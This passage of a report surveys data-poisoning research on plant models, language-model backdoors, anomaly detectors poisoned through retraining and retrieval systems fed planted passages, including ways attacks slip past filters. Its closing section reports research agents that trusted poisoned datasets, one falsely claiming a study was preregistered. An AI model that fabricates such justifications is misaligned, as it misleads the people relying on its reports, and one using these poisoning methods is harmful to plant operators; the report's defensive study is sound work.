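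To compare defences, they measured the percentage by which each one reduced the model's error:

gain = 100 × (error without defence − error with defence) / error without defence

A negative gain means that the defender would have done better to leave the poisoned data alone. For most defences, the gain was negative when the attacker mostly wanted to hide. Even at α = 1, some defences helped only while less than about 15 percent of the data was false. They generally did worse still on the neural networks. Without a defence, however, the hidden attacks caused less error than the open ones.

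In a separate invented example, the researchers gave TRIM the exact number of false points, but it still began to miss some once false points reached about 24 percent of the data. The researchers suggest that by then the model has moved so far towards the false points that the genuine points have larger errors, as happens in the averaging example.

The experiments probably understate how well the filters can work. Several filters need a preset number of points to drop, and the researchers set it at 40 percent because they were testing up to 45 percent poisoning. When only a small share of the data was false, most of the points these filters dropped must have been genuine. A plant with better information about the likely share could choose a lower figure, but it would rarely have that information.

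### BayesClean

The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, requires neither a trusted set nor an estimate of how many points are false. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation as well as a value. The standard deviation grows if false points conflict with genuine ones. BayesClean accepts points within half a standard deviation of the prediction, flags those between half and one and a half for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, it also rejected the flagged points.

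BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when few points were false and the attack was not stealthy. It beat most of them when more than about 20 to 30 percent of the data was false, even against stealthy attacks. It also helped in many of the neural network tests, though those models were still harder to defend. DUTI did well too, except on the Boston house price data, where it had only eight trusted records.

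The method discards a lot of good data. If the errors in clean data follow a normal curve, only about 38 percent of them fall within half a standard deviation. A large dataset can tolerate this loss, but plant records contain few failures, and the record of a bearing that wore out unusually fast is the kind that lies far from the prediction. The formula in the paper is also worth checking before use, because it compares absolute values and does not describe quite the same symmetrical band as the text.

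Removing false points may not be enough, either. In the averaging example, half a deviation around the poisoned mean runs from about 0.88 to 1.03. A filter that keeps only readings in this band would remove all thirty false readings at 0.85, but the genuine readings it keeps would also centre on the wrong value. Their mean is 0.958, which barely improves the estimate. Regression on many varied inputs is less extreme, because the false points do not shift every prediction equally, and BayesClean did improve results in the experiments. But a cleaned dataset can still carry the effect of the poison, because the poison influenced the filter's standard for normal data.

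### World models used for control

A world model predicts how a system will respond to an action, so a controller can compare actions before choosing one. An error in the model therefore affects what the machine does as well as the predictions a planner reads. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attacked such models in simulated robot tasks. They looked for a slightly wrong world model that would lead to poor plans, then altered training data to push the model being trained towards it. They kept each alteration close to the size of the model's ordinary prediction errors.

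Each model was trained on a million clean records and then updated on 5,000, of which the attacker could alter a tenth. Task scores fell by between 4 and 25 percent across twelve tasks. The researchers tried to find the altered records with CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time until they become noticeable. CUSUM separated poisoned from clean data fairly well on an object-pushing task when the attacker made little effort to hide. It scored 0.864, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At the stealthier setting used for the main results, the score fell to 0.509.

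TRIM also made the results worse on a walking task. Hu and colleagues suspect that the false records caused it to remove clean ones.

One weakness of the attack is that, in the main tests, the attacker knew the victim's exact model. Another is that the updated models predicted less accurately in use. On the pushing task, their relative error rose from 0.080 to 0.171. A plant that compared predictions with what its equipment then did might notice this, but only after the controller had begun to act on the poisoned model. On the pushing task, random alterations also lowered the score more than the designed ones did, so badly corrupted data may do similar harm without a skilled attacker.

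### Code generators that learn unsafe habits

Engineers also use AI to write software, and this AI can be poisoned with code that works. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studies an attack in which each poisoned example pairs an ordinary task description with code that does the task but has a security flaw. The attack has no trigger, so there is no odd word or symbol to search for. It is also targeted, so the trained model writes normal code for most requests and insecure code for requests like those in the poisoned examples.

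Improta trained three small code models on 1,200 Python examples, up to 20 percent of them poisoned, and tried three ways to find the poisoned ones. Two of these methods use the trained model's internal representations of the examples. Spectral signature analysis finds the directions in which the representations vary most and flags the examples that lie far out along them. Activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups by the activations they produce in the model, in the hope that one group will contain the poisoned examples.

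Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering worked well. Improta measured them by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of poisoned examples found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Spectral signatures reached 0.34 at best and activation clustering 0.40, both with a fifth of the data poisoned. In one configuration, activation clustering flagged 61 percent of a clean dataset as poisoned. Both methods assume that poisoned examples produce different internal representations in the model, but here the poisoned examples were competent solutions to ordinary tasks.

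The third method, static analysis, ignores the model and searches the code itself for known kinds of flaw. Improta used a tool called Semgrep.

| Poisoned examples out of 1,200 | Found | Missed | Clean examples flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 91 | 91 |
| 60 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 115 |
| 120 | 73 | 47 | 62 | 135 |
| 240 | 149 | 91 | 38 | 187 |

This was the best of the three, and it needs few enough resources to use as a first check. But with 60 poisoned examples, an engineer unaware of the attack would see 115 flags instead of 91, and most of the 115 would be false alarms. About four in ten poisoned examples also got through at every level of poisoning.

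The models in this study are old and have at most a few hundred million parameters, so larger ones might represent the difference between safe and unsafe code more clearly. A more lasting problem for plants is that Semgrep can only find flaws that someone has written a rule for. A PLC program that reports vibration at half its true value breaks no general rule of secure programming.

### A few hundred documents in a language model

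Training a large language model on more clean text does not necessarily dilute the effect of a few hundred poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. 250 documents were enough for every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

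For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. A defender who thinks in percentages would probably ignore such a small share, and the share shrinks further as training sets grow. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a trained model using a smaller dataset. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger, even when the prompt contained a similar phrase.

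A backdoor that subtly changes a maintenance procedure might need more documents than one that produces gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

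*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which 0.1 percent of the text used to pretrain a 4-billion-parameter model was poisoned. Right after pretraining, the backdoor's success rate was only 0.2 percent, even when the model had 32 attempts at each task. The rate rose to 22.5 percent after instruction training, and was 24.2 and then 20.0 percent after two further kinds of training. These results come from a single run, and the rate for one attempt may be much lower. But they suggest that a developer who tests a model only right after pretraining could miss a backdoor that appears later.

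Some kinds of poisoning fade more during instruction training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied false text planted in public discussions to make a model prefer one named thing over another. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1 percent of the text raised this preference by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after instruction training. Models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15 percent of the effect.

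The kind of behaviour being taught may explain part of the difference. A trigger phrase doesn't appear in clean text, so no clean document contradicts what the poison teaches about it. A poisoned opinion about a well-known subject has to compete with all the other training data on that subject. If this is right, rare plant facts such as the pump's torque value are vulnerable, because a few false documents could outnumber the one true source.

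### Poisoned models that pass their exams

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) poisoned a common training dataset without using a trigger. They replaced 0.001 percent of its tokens (word fragments) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but matched clean models on the benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical AI.

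According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, one version of the attack needed 2,000 false articles on vaccines and raised harmful content by 4.8 percent. A benchmark on other subjects would be unlikely to detect such a small rise. The problem is worse for maintenance assistants, because a general engineering exam is unlikely to include the grease interval of a particular pump.

Alber and colleagues had more success checking what the model wrote than relying on its test scores. Comparing its statements with a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. The method's F1 score of 85.7 percent implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm. A plant could build a similar check from its manufacturers' data sheets, at least for the values they cover.

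Some poison may be impossible to find by searching the training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text has no visible connection with that trait. Their attack survived 11 defences that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. It survived even when the defender knew exactly how the attacker had made the poison. They recommend also examining the trained model's internals and auditing its behaviour.

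### What provenance records and signatures can prove

If a filter cannot recognise false data by its content, the defender can check where the data came from. A provenance record lists the origin of each item and everything that has happened to it since. For a vibration reading, it would name the sensor, the time, the program that scaled the signal and the person who labelled it. The record can include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the data. A digital signature ties that fingerprint to the holder of a secret key.

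These tools work well against changes made after the data was collected. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that could poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. The dataset consists of links, so an attacker who takes over an abandoned web address can change what later users download. A hash of each original image would expose the swap. Similarly, if a device next to the pump signs each hour's readings, any readings an attacker later changes in the historian will no longer match their signatures.

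A valid signature shows who signed the data and that it has not changed since, but not whether the data was true. If a scaling error in the PLC program halves every reading, the device will sign the halved values. A repair record with the wrong pump number can also have a valid signature. An attacker who controls the signing device can produce as many valid signatures as they need.

Processing creates new data that the original signatures do not cover, as when software averages hourly readings into daily ones. The software has to sign the result, so the defender must trust that program too. Much of the text that language models learn from has no signature, and signing it now would only certify its current contents, including any poisoned text.

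Provenance records can still strengthen a filter, because they let the defender compare sources instead of single readings. Suppose all thirty readings at 0.85 came from one device and the other seventy came from elsewhere. No single reading looks odd, but the two groups differ by 0.15, which is more than four standard errors. The defender would have good reason to inspect that device, which might be under attack, badly calibrated or attached to a pump that really is different. An attacker can defeat this comparison by altering one reading from each of thirty devices instead, which may take little more effort in a plant full of identical equipment.

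## How retraining on live plant data can teach a model to accept faults

A filter such as TRIM checks a training set once, before the model goes into use. Many plant models are then periodically updated with data collected during operation, which is called online retraining. This lets the model adjust as the equipment changes, but it also lets a sensor that slowly becomes inaccurate, or an attacker who fakes its readings, change what the model treats as normal.

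### Why plants retrain their detectors

An anomaly detector that is never retrained will eventually raise alarms about equipment that is working normally, because pumps wear, operators adjust settings and water gets warmer in summer. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites a test on two datasets from the same plant at different times. The plant had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data, and the researchers had to retrain it.

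*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) notes that labels for live data are often impractical or impossible to get in time. Retraining therefore usually goes ahead without them.

Retraining can also weaken a detector even when the data is sound. *Catching Every Ripple* (2026) split a changing dataset into five parts and fine-tuned a detector on each new part. On the last two parts, this detector did worse than one that was trained once and made only small adjustments as data arrived. *METANOIA* (2025) warns that simply adding continual training to an intrusion detector makes it worse at detecting intrusions.

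### Reconstruction, residual and threshold

Many of these detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and try to rebuild it. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes one that takes 20 successive readings of four signals, or 80 numbers, compresses them to 53 and rebuilds the 80. It trains only on data from normal operation, so it learns to rebuild normal combinations well, such as a tank level that rises while the inlet valve is open. If the level rises while the valve is shut, the rebuilt readings will probably differ noticeably from the measured ones.

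At each moment, the residual is the largest difference between the rebuilt and measured values on any sensor. The detector raises an alarm if

smallest residual in the last W readings > τ

where τ is the threshold. Every residual in the window must exceed τ, so a brief spike does not cause a false alarm. The drawback is that a single residual below τ is enough to prevent an alarm.

Kravchik and colleagues assume that the plant retrains its detector only on data that raised no alarm. This sensible precaution keeps sudden faults out of the training data. But a fault that grows in small steps can still get in, because retraining on each step changes what the detector accepts as normal, so that the next step raises no alarm either.

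The same precaution can exclude legitimate changes. If the utility permanently raises a tank's operating level by more than the threshold, every new reading triggers an alarm and none enters the training data. The detector will not adapt until an engineer overrides it.

### From 50 to 70 centimetres without an alarm

Suppose a detector watches one tank and has learned a single number, a normal level of 50 cm. It raises an alarm when a reading is more than 5 cm away from that level. At each retraining, it averages the old level equally with the new readings, which an attacker always keeps 4 cm above the old level *c*:

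new level = (c + (c + 4)) / 2 = c + 2

| Round | Level before retraining | Reading | Residual | Level after retraining | Difference from the original 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 54 | 4 | 52 | 4 |
| 2 | 52 | 56 | 4 | 54 | 6 |
| 3 | 54 | 58 | 4 | 56 | 8 |
| 10 | 68 | 72 | 4 | 70 | 22 |

(All values are in centimetres, and the last column compares the reading with 50.)

After ten rounds the detector centres on 70 cm and has raised no alarms. The error matters if other equipment relies on the sensor. Suppose a pump is set to stop when the level reading falls to 20 cm. If the sensor reads 20 cm too high, the tank will be empty before the pump stops.

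Giving new data less weight slows this process but does not prevent it. If the new readings counted for a tenth of the average instead of half, the level would move by 0.4 cm a round and take 50 rounds to reach 70 cm. The detector would also adapt more slowly to legitimate changes.

The example makes the attacker's job look easier than it is. By round ten, a true reading of 50 would raise an alarm, so the attacker has to keep faking the sensor. Kravchik and colleagues set a harder task, in which the poisoned detector must miss the planned attack without raising an alarm on normal data.

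### The same drift with no attacker

Suppose the level sensor is losing its calibration, with no attacker involved, and reads 2 cm higher at each retraining while the water stays at 50 cm. The first reading is 52 cm, which gives a residual of 2 cm and moves the learned level to 51 cm. The next two residuals are 3 and 3.5 cm, and later ones approach 4 cm without reaching it. After ten rounds, the sensor reads 70 cm, the learned level is about 68 cm, and the detector has raised no alarm.

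In general, the residual settles at the drift per round divided by the weight given to new data. With a weight of one half and a threshold of 5 cm, a sensor that drifts by less than 2.5 cm a round never triggers an alarm.

Frequent retraining can therefore hide a fault that less frequent retraining would reveal. If the sensor drifts by 1 cm a week and the utility retrains weekly, the residual never exceeds 2 cm. If the utility retrains every four weeks, the learned level moves to 52 cm after the first four weeks, but the sensor reads 58 cm by the end of the eighth. The 6 cm residual triggers the alarm.

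Other sensors may help, because a false rise in level has no matching change in flow. An autoencoder that models both may detect the mismatch early on. But if the mismatch grows slowly enough, retraining can teach the detector to accept that too.

The fault is even harder to detect if a controller uses the failing sensor to hold the tank at 50 cm. Whenever the reading rises, the controller lets water out. This keeps the reading at 50 while the real level falls, so a detector that monitors only this sensor can't detect the drift.

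Greenhouse detectors retrain on recent data because crops grow and heating needs vary with the season. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker could disguise tampering as these normal changes by adding small, slowly drifting anomalies over several weeks, until the detector accepts clearly abnormal conditions. A sudden rise in humidity could then pass without an alarm.

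### What a frozen reference model can and cannot settle

One safeguard is a frozen reference model, an earlier copy of the detector that the plant never retrains. In the tank example, the frozen copy still centres on 50. It accepts the attacker's first reading of 54 but raises an alarm in round two, when the reading is 56. When the sensor is failing instead, it raises an alarm in round three.

The frozen model would also raise an alarm at a real change in the process. Suppose the tank really fills 2 cm higher each month as demand falls after the summer. The readings are identical to those from the failing sensor, so the frozen model raises an alarm from the third month onwards. No model can distinguish the two cases using only this sensor, so someone has to measure the level another way.

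If the higher level is real, the utility can replace the reference with a newer copy. If the utility replaced the reference on a fixed schedule without measuring the tank, it would drift too, in larger and less frequent steps.

A wider limit on the frozen model would cause fewer false alarms, but the utility would have to tolerate more drift. With a limit of 10 cm, the attacker's readings would not trigger an alarm until round five, when they reach 62 cm and the retrained detector centres on 58 cm.

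A frozen model may still miss drift that does not accumulate. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) added artificial drift to data to study monitors that compare a model's predictions with what happens. The monitors missed drift that swung evenly above and below zero. In some cases the system failed before its internal monitor could respond, and the paper recommends using a separate system for monitoring.

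### Seven attacks on a water-treatment detector

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai were the first to show that an attacker could poison a neural network detector in an industrial control system through online retraining. They used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore. The dataset records 51 sensor and actuator values every second, over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks.

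The researchers chose seven attacks that fake a tank's level reading so that the tank overflows or runs dry. The recordings did not include the true levels during the attacks, so the researchers simulated the attacks by making the same changes to normal data. They assumed an attacker who controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains.

Two methods of making the poisoned data were tested. Interpolation moves the false readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps that raise no alarm. The back-gradient method works backwards through the detector's training to calculate which small change to the false readings would help the attack most. Neither method was consistently better on the SWaT data.

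The table gives the number of poisoning samples that interpolation needed. Each sample is a series of false readings covering at least one normal cycle of the signal. Sequence length is the number of successive readings that the autoencoder rebuilds together.

| False level reading | Threshold | Length 2 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise (attack 3) | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
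| Slow fall (attack 16) | 0.1 | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Jump to a high level (attack 7) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Jump to a high level (attack 32) | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Jump to a high level (attack 33) | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Jump to a low level (attack 31) | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| Jump to a low level (attack 36) | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

The default threshold was 0.2, or a fifth of a sensor's normal range. At that setting, the two gradual attacks needed only one or two poisoned samples at every sequence length, because their residuals were already small and the poison had to change the detector only slightly. The researchers therefore tested both attacks again at 0.1, where the slow fall succeeded only against the shortest sequences.

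Other attacks took far more poisoned data. Kravchik and colleagues conclude that most attacks needed long runs of it, often exceeding the amount of training data. In their tests on artificial signals, the training set was as long as ten poisoning samples, and the back-gradient method needed between 12 and 85 samples to hide the largest attacks, depending on the sequence length.

The number of poisoned samples matters because each one needs its own round of retraining. At one round a week, 39 samples would take nine months. In that time, changes in the plant could undo the poisoning, or an operator could notice the false readings.

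The researchers recommend a lower threshold and longer sequences. On the SWaT data, they could lower the threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Increasing the sequence length from 1 to 40 slightly reduced the average F1 score for detecting attacks, from 0.846 to 0.824. But SWaT covers only eleven days, and a plant that runs through all four seasons may well need a higher threshold.

Their third suggestion is a dual detector, which runs two models with different sequence lengths and raises an alarm if either one does. The attacker then has to find poison that works on both. The researchers tested this with interpolation on artificial signals:

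| Detector | Samples to hide an attack of size 0.4 | Samples to hide an attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Sequence length 22 | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

The larger attack needed nearly five times as much poison against the pair as against the two detectors separately. This is promising, but it comes from one pair of models, and the researchers did not repeat it on plant data. A dual detector also offers less protection against the failing level sensor, because both models may retrain on the same slow drift.

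### Why an earlier paper found the detectors robust

A year earlier, two of the same researchers had reported much more reassuring results in *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020). They tried to use poisoning to hide ten SWaT attacks from a similar autoencoder, and failed with all ten at full size. Four passed when scaled down, though one of those needed no poisoning because its residual was already below the detection threshold. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and lowering the threshold stopped the other.

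The papers differ mainly in the false readings that the attacker wants to hide. The earlier paper used the values recorded during the attacks, and most of those values lay far outside the normal range. One level sensor reached 1.81 on a scale where the highest training value was 1.0. The later paper simulated attacks that changed a reading by no more than the width of its normal range.

The size of the false readings is the most likely explanation for the difference, although the researchers did not test it separately. Sequence length does not explain it, because the earlier paper used a length of two, which was generally the easiest to poison in the later paper. The number of sensors does not explain it either. The earlier detector started with two signals and the later ones had three or four, which should have made the later ones harder to poison.

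The earlier result is therefore good news mainly about extreme values, not about believable false readings.

### When the plant reacts to the poison

Both papers used recorded or artificial data, which does not change in response to a false reading. In a running plant, controllers act on the reading and change other signals that the detector also monitors. In their 2022 paper, Kravchik and colleagues tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant.

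In one attack, a sensor overstated the flow out of a separator for almost three hours. The controller closed a valve to compensate, and liquid built up in the separator. When the false readings stopped, the valve opened and a surge of liquid overfilled the next vessel, which shut the plant down.

The researchers hid all four attacks with 4 to 11 poisoning samples. The attacks set off between 73 and 349 alerts before the poisoning. Afterward, three set off none, and the fourth set off 71 just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

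Preparing the attacks was much harder than with recorded data. Poisoned data could shut the plant down too early, so the researchers had to train one model to predict how the plant would respond and another to predict shutdowns. For one attack, the shutdown model used 19,537 simulated cases. Few attackers could experiment on that scale without an accurate simulation of the plant.

Poisoning also worked less well when the attacker designed the samples for a different detector from the one in use. In tests on artificial signals, samples made for an autoencoder never hid the attack from a convolutional neural network. They still reduced that network's residual by a similar amount, so a plant should not rely on such a mismatch alone.

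An accidental fault needs none of this preparation. Kravchik and colleagues compare their false readings with a fixed error to a miscalibrated sensor, and those set to a fixed value to a stuck sensor. A real sensor with either fault could feed the same kind of data into retraining. The fault would not be timed to avoid alarms, but the tank example shows that slow drift can occur without triggering them, even without deliberate timing.

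### What newer studies add

There is still little direct evidence on retrained plant detectors. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, say that corrupted training data has been studied much less than attacks on finished detectors. They cite the 2021 and 2022 papers on poisoning through online retraining. The 2022 paper reproduced the basic finding on two more water datasets and in the chemical plant simulation, but these tests come largely from the same researchers, and none used a working plant.

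Ozbek and colleagues tested how detectors perform when attack data gets into their supposedly normal training data, for instance because someone mislabelled a period in the archive. They trained 11 kinds of detector on SWaT. Adding attack records equal to 1 percent of the normal data cut the F1 score of the best one, an autoencoder designed for sequences, from 0.88 to 0.44.

Simpler methods were more stable. Principal component analysis, which summarises the readings by the main ways they vary together, started at 0.81 and never fell below 0.77. Isolation forest, which flags readings that are easy to separate from the rest, barely declined, but it started at only 0.73 and missed 42 percent of attack readings even with clean training data.

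These detectors were trained once, on data that included whole attack records. Retraining only on alarm-free data might have kept many of those records out, so the study does not show how well the simpler methods would work under slow drift. It does show that operators should not choose a detector based only on its score on clean data. The test also favoured the detectors, because the researchers set every alarm threshold with clean, labelled data.

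When a model trains continually, the old examples it keeps can be another weak point. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) studies a detector for computer network traffic that stores some past examples and mixes them into each update, so that it keeps detecting older kinds of attack. A corrupted example in this store can affect every later update.

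When the researchers gave the stored examples wrong labels, accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053, which anyone would notice. Accuracy stayed above 0.97 when they instead hid a trigger in the timing of the traffic, yet 95 to 100 percent of attacks with the trigger passed as harmless. That range covers six of the nine tests, because the other three gave impossible values above 100 percent. An average that weighted every type of traffic equally fell from 0.996 to as low as 0.893, so a defender who looked beyond overall accuracy would have had some warning.

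*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proposes checking successive batches of training data against each other. It proves that, under certain assumptions about noise, the model still converges if the number of poisoned batches grows more slowly than the total number of batches. That condition covers an attacker who strikes only occasionally, but not a sensor that is slowly losing its calibration, because every new batch contains the sensor's error.

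## How false records and planted documents spread through retrieval and reuse

A false document in a retrieval system can change answers as soon as the system indexes it, whereas corrupted training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. The document doesn't change the language model, so testing the model on its own won't reveal the problem.

### From a folder of manuals to an answer

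Suppose a technician asks the water utility's maintenance assistant what torque the bearing housing bolts on pump 12 need. The assistant can find the answer only if software has already split the manuals into short passages. *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (Ganie, Ezzini and Marazi, 2026) describes a system that cuts device manuals into 512-token passages. Neighbouring passages overlap by 64 tokens so that a cut is less likely to split a table row.

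An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers (1,024 in this system), with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. The software stores these lists in an index. When the technician asks the question, the system turns that into a list too and looks for the closest matches, often by cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

A is the list for the question, and B is the list for a passage. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. The system passes the few best matches to the language model, which uses them to write its answer.

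Similarity measures whether a passage is about the right subject, not whether it is true or up to date. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives a construction example in which an engineer asks which grade of concrete a station needs. A document from 2024 overrides those from 2020 and 2022, but a standard search returns all three because they all match the question, so the system can give an outdated answer even without an attack.

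False entries can reach the index in several ways:

| False entry | How it gets in | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Manual page | An insider uploads an altered copy, or an old revision stays in the folder | The assistant gives 80 N·m instead of 60 |
| Work order | A technician files a repair under the wrong pump | The assistant reports a new bearing in a pump that still has its old one |
| Log entry | A technician saves the assistant's wrong diagnosis | The assistant later cites the diagnosis as a past case |

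### A few planted passages can be enough

The best-known attack on retrieval is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for this kind of system. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then writes passages meant to turn up in the search and lead the model to give that answer. Each passage joins two pieces of text, one for each purpose. For the pump, the first piece could repeat the technician's question, and the second could state that the bolts need 80 N·m.

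In a test on general-knowledge questions, the researchers added five such passages per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The system gave the attacker's answer 97 percent of the time. The attacker could not read the store or query the model, and needed only a way to add text, which an employee who can upload documents has. The models tested included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, so the rate may differ for current models.

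Five passages are about 0.0002 percent of that store, but the share matters little, as with the 250 poisoned training documents in the study by Souly and colleagues. If the system retrieves five passages and all five are planted, the model receives nothing from the real manual.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the false passages retrieved outnumber the correct ones. This requirement makes the attack harder on subjects that many documents cover. It protects a factory much less when only one page gives the torque value, because two planted passages would outnumber that page.

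The same paper presents an attack called CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted passage per question. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that the attack presents the false answer as a correction, using phrases such as "the latest data confirms". Plants receive genuine corrections from manufacturers, so a false service bulletin that raises a torque from 60 to 80 N·m would look routine.

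An attacker may not need to know the query in advance. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) added one false rule to a store of 60. A simulated control system retrieved three rules from the store for each command, and the false rule reached the model for 17 of 20 commands. A rule picked at random would reach it for about one command in 20. The researchers filled the false rule with words that occur in many commands, and in one case it scored 0.844 against 0.832 for the best genuine rule. They counted a success whenever the false rule reached the model, so the result does not show how often the model would have obeyed it.

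### Why filters do better in tests than they should

Many defences score the retrieved passages and remove suspicious ones before the model reads them. Published results for these filters are often close to perfect. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 evaluations and found that many used planted text that was easy to spot. In at least eight, the planted passages contained the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's do, and in five others they stood out by their unusual length or repetition. Twelve of the 21 did not report how many genuine documents the filter removed at the setting it would use in practice.

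The researchers then took away the giveaways and left the false claims in place.

| Filter | Change to the planted text | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | Remove the question at the start | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Pad to normal length with shuffled words | 0% | 82.7% |
| The researchers' own filter | Pad to normal length with shuffled words | 0% | 98.6% |

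In the RAGuard test, 93 percent of the passages still reached the search results without the question, so the attacker loses little by leaving it out.

Much of the damage came from badly placed thresholds. After the padding, the researchers' own filter still ranked most planted passages as more suspicious than genuine ones, but nearly all of them now fell below its alarm threshold. Setting the threshold to wrongly flag 5 percent of genuine passages reduced the share of planted passages it missed to 32.1 percent. However, the filter would then remove one genuine passage in 20, which in an industrial plant could include the page with the correct torque.

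Solanki and colleagues' filter may have a similar weakness. It removed every false rule in their tests, but one of its two detectors flags rules that mix vocabulary from several categories, which is how the researchers had written the false rules. A false rule that uses vocabulary from only one category might get through.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that a defence that checks only the surface of the text relies on material the attacker controls. Kumar and Sahaym exclude the hardest case for an industrial plant, a fluent false statement from a legitimate source. A wrong torque value in a real manufacturer's manual has no odd wording, length or origin for a filter to detect.

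### The closest evidence from industry

No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons maintenance or engineering documents and measures the effect on a retrieval system. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Filomeno and colleagues, 2026) studies whether retrieval from industrial troubleshooting manuals helps operators find the right procedure, but does not examine tampering.

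Ganie and colleagues built a system that reads manuals and writes settings to industrial devices, so a false value could go straight into a controller. In 15 test runs on five devices, it never wrote a wrong value without an error or a refusal, but the tests were small and artificial. The researchers discuss planted values but did not test them. They say the main remaining risk is a plausible value that ranks highly and lies within the permitted range. For one common protocol, permitted register addresses run from 1 to 65,534, so a range check would accept almost any wrong address.

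Retrieval is also harder with real documents. In the researchers' own benchmark, the right passage was among the top ten results for 96 percent of questions. With an unmodified 254-page robot manual, the figure fell to 40 percent. A planted passage would then have less competition, because the genuine one would often be missing from the results.

The system also ranks conflicting revisions of a manual only by relevance. Ganie and colleagues propose giving newer or more authoritative documents more weight, which would help with the outdated concrete specification. An attacker could exploit this rule by giving a planted page a recent date, unless the system verifies dates and authors separately.

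### Research agents that blamed the method

AI agents can also fetch poisoned data for themselves. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that searched for datasets, analysed them and wrote up the findings. The agents' instructions did not mention any dataset. The researchers altered real datasets, added misleading descriptions and made the copies available through four public data platforms.

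In 450 runs, the agents downloaded the poisoned dataset 84 percent of the time, and 49.6 percent of runs ended with its false findings reported without a caveat. The agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6.0 percent), and in 23 of those they attributed the oddities to errors of method or reporting rather than to deliberate manipulation. Some agents invented reasons to trust the data. One falsely wrote that the researchers behind the poisoned dataset had registered their study in advance.

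More critical instructions reduced the attack's success, but mainly because the agents downloaded the poisoned data less often. They did not reliably get better at recognising it. In a second set of 450 runs, the researchers tried two defences:

| Instructions | Poison affected the results | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Short research request | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Request plus the role of a rigorous scientist | 55.3% | 30.7% |
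| Role plus a five-part audit of the data | 8.7% | 77.3% |

With the audit, no run reported poisoned findings without a caveat. The strongest warning signs were disagreement with related datasets and simple statistical anomalies, such as impossible values. The audit wrongly advised against using genuine datasets in three cases.

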